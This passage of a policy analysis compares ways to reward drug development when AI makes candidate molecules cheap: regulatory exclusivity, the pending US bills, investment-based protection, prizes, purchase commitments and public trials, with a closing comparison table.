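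Syed doesn't specify how many years exclusivity should last, and the proposal's effects would depend mostly on that number. When Congress created exclusivity for biologics, economists paid by the original manufacturers proposed 12 to 14 years, those paid by generic manufacturers proposed five, and Congress settled on 12. Lobbying would matter even more if exclusivity were a drug's only protection.

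With cheap molecules, a company could also abuse testing exclusivity in a new way, by starting small trials of many molecules to keep rivals away from them. But by Paul and his colleagues' estimates, animal tests and a phase 1 trial cost about $20 million, while a patent application costs about $2,000 in fees, so hoarding molecules this way would be much more expensive than hoarding them with patents is now. A deadline for moving to the next trial would limit hoarding further.

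Durvasula and Ouellette also want the FDA to run a new form of exclusivity in place of patents. They use an economic model to work out how to make the drugs that help patients most the most profitable to develop. Patents do not do this now, since the two found no link between the size of a drug's patent portfolio and its quality rating. A regulator could do so only with evidence of how much better a drug is than existing treatments, which many trials do not collect.

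#### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering much smaller changes. C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents and is led by two former directors of the US patent office, asked congressional leaders on 4 December to keep six bills out of any year-end package. One bill would presume that certain settlements between original and generic manufacturers are anticompetitive, whereas courts now judge them case by case. Syed would go further and ban every settlement in which a patent owner gives a challenger something for staying off the market. Another bill would let a company enforce only one patent from a group of related ones. C4IP argues that such limits would discourage investment and eventually leave patients with fewer drugs and higher prices.

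These bills would hardly affect the test molecule, because a good compound patent gives it nearly all its protection and the bills do not help a drug without one. They would matter more for a drug like Esbriet, which has 20 patents. Syed compares reforms within the patent system to a game of whack-a-mole, because companies find a new tactic whenever lawmakers block an old one.

### Protection tied to the sum invested

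Drug companies have argued for decades that patents must be strong because developing drugs is slow, costly and risky. In Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery*, legal adviser Christopher Garrison argues that, by the same reasoning, protection should shrink if AI makes development quicker, cheaper and less risky. He suggests that a future system might base protection and prices openly on how much a company invested, because investment may be easier to judge than inventiveness.

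One simple version would end a drug's exclusivity and allow copies once the company had earned back its costs plus 10% a year. The test molecule's protection would last 6.9 years if it earned $200 million a year, 2.2 years if it earned $500 million, and almost 18 years if it earned only $120 million. A company would do no worse with a molecule that cost nothing to find than with one that took a decade to find, and it could not keep a large windfall from either.

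Companies would, however, lose much of their reason to control costs. If the test molecule's developer reported an extra $100 million of spending, it would get about one more year without copies. Auditors would also have to decide how to count spending on failed candidates. By the stage costs given earlier, a successful drug accounts for only about a third of what a company spends on trials and review per approval, so a rule that ignored failures would stop most research. Companies would also have less reason to look for the drugs that help the most people, because a very successful drug would earn them no more than a modestly successful one.

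### Paying from public funds

Governments can also pay for the result directly and let copies onto the market at once. This could cost less than it sounds, because buyers of the test drug would otherwise pay the company profits worth about $1.4 billion at launch under a valid patent. If a government paid the same sum on the day of approval, the company would be just as well off, and a monopoly price would not keep anyone from getting the drug.

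#### Prizes

The Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick, cheap test that would help doctors avoid prescribing antibiotics needlessly. It opened in 2014, and the judges awarded it in 2024 to Sysmex Astrego, whose test shows within about 45 minutes which antibiotic should work against a urinary infection. The prize succeeded, but it took ten years and offered only about a hundredth of what the test molecule's trials cost.

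A prize for the test molecule would have to exceed $1 billion. The organisers must set the amount before anyone knows how good the drug will be, so they could set it too low to attract any entrants or so high that the public pays for a windfall. Companies must also believe that a future government will pay the prize.

#### Purchase commitments

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poorer countries. It added a subsidy to the price of early doses, and in return manufacturers promised to supply later doses at no more than $3.50 each. By 2020, programmes using these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

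The commitment is weaker evidence that such promises pay for new products. Pfizer and GSK, the first two suppliers, had nearly finished developing their vaccines when it began, so the money mostly encouraged them to build factories and sell cheaply. The first vaccine from a new supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019. A buyer's promise would suit the test molecule if it guaranteed enough sales to repay the trials, but a company that must first spend money for a decade may doubt that the buyer will keep its word.

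#### Publicly funded trials

The US government paid for a trial of finasteride, an old drug for enlarged prostates, in nearly 19,000 men. In 2003 the trial reported about a quarter fewer prostate cancers among men who took the drug. But the men who got cancer on finasteride had aggressive tumours slightly more often, and Roin reports that this kept most doctors from prescribing it. No company could expect a patent, so none had reason to fund the follow-up studies or market the new use. Roin feared that the delay was causing thousands of deaths. Longer follow-up, published in 2013, found fewer cancers but no difference in survival, so the doctors' caution probably did little harm.

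Roin doubts that governments could routinely develop unpatentable drugs, because only the companies that dropped the best candidates know about them, government laboratories lack the skills to improve them, Congress underfunds trials, and nobody promotes the results. AI weakens the first two objections, since public models can propose candidates and more software for improving them is becoming available, but trials would still lack money. The need for promotion varies by case. In 2020, British doctors began using the cheap steroid dexamethasone almost as soon as a publicly funded trial showed that it cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

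Public trials also cost society less than a company would budget for them. Roin cites a finding that government-funded cancer trials cost only 6.5% more than the care the same patients would have received anyway. A public insurer already pays for that care. If it also paid for the test molecule's trials, it would spend at most $1 billion, about $400 million less than buyers would pay under a patent. However, it would bear the losses when drugs failed.

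### Who would gain

Owners of the strongest AI systems would gain most if owners could patent whatever their machines produced. They could also use their contracts to claim part of what their customers found. They would gain much less if protection came from completing trials, because a molecule alone would earn nothing, and an AI company would have to sell its services or pay for its own trials. Large drug companies, which can afford trials, would then be in a stronger position than start-ups that only do discovery.

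Generic manufacturers would gain from shorter tiers, and even more from prizes and public trials, which would let them sell from the first day. Long exclusivity of the kind Roin proposes would hurt them. Today they can defeat a weak patent and earn 180 days as the only generic, but they could not challenge a fixed period that the FDA enforces. But they would save the legal costs and know exactly when they could start selling.

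The effect on patients in poorer countries depends largely on whether their governments copy the American rules. TRIPS lets the poorest countries refuse patents on medicines until 2033, and it lets any member license a patented drug without the owner's consent under certain conditions. Regulatory exclusivity can undo these freedoms, because a licensed manufacturer still needs approval and the regulator may not be allowed to rely on the original trials. If the United States replaced patents with exclusivity and required its trading partners to do the same, some countries could end up with less access to cheaper copies. Garrison, borrowing a term from the scholar Peter Drahos, calls the steady spread of stronger protection a ratchet.

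Patients with diseases that mainly affect the poor would gain little from any form of exclusivity, since exclusivity works only when somebody can pay a high price. Purchase commitments and public trials are the proposals most likely to bring them new drugs. Cheap discovery makes both more useful, because a charity or government with a small research budget could start from good drug candidates and spend nearly all of its budget on testing.

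| Proposal | What it rewards | Who pays for trials | The cheap molecule that costs $1 billion to test | Main way to game it | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File without an inventor | A new, non-obvious idea | Company, repaid by high prices | Developed if new and not obvious | Filing on huge numbers of untested molecules | Patent Act |
| Weaker right for AI inventions | An idea from a machine | Company, repaid by high prices | Dropped if the right runs from filing | Naming a chemist as inventor | New law; TRIPS limits it |
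| Patent grades | The size of the idea | Company, repaid by high prices | Probably dropped | Fighting for a higher grade | Patent Act; conflicts with TRIPS |
| Exclusivity tiered by AI savings | Costs that AI did not save | Company, repaid by high prices | Depends on its patent | Hiding the use of AI | Drug law and some trade agreements |
| Long exclusivity for completed trials | Evidence from trials | Company, repaid by high prices | Developed | Running longer trials than necessary | Drug law |
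| Exclusivity in exchange for patents | Evidence, with more for important drugs | Company, repaid by high prices | Developed if the period is long enough | Token trials to reserve molecules | Drug law |
| Protection tied to investment | Money spent | Company, repaid up to a limit | Developed, with copies after about 7 years | Inflating costs | New law and audits; TRIPS if it replaces patents |
| Prizes | A result that meets set criteria | Company, repaid by the public | Developed if the prize exceeds $1 billion | Meeting the criteria with little benefit to patients | Budget, and a rule that winners allow copies |
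| Purchase commitments | Doses delivered | Company, repaid by governments or donors | Developed if the promised sales are large enough | Collecting subsidies on products already near market | Budget and contracts |
| Public trials | Evidence from trials | Taxpayers | Developed if the budget allows | Getting public money for trials a company would have run | Budget |
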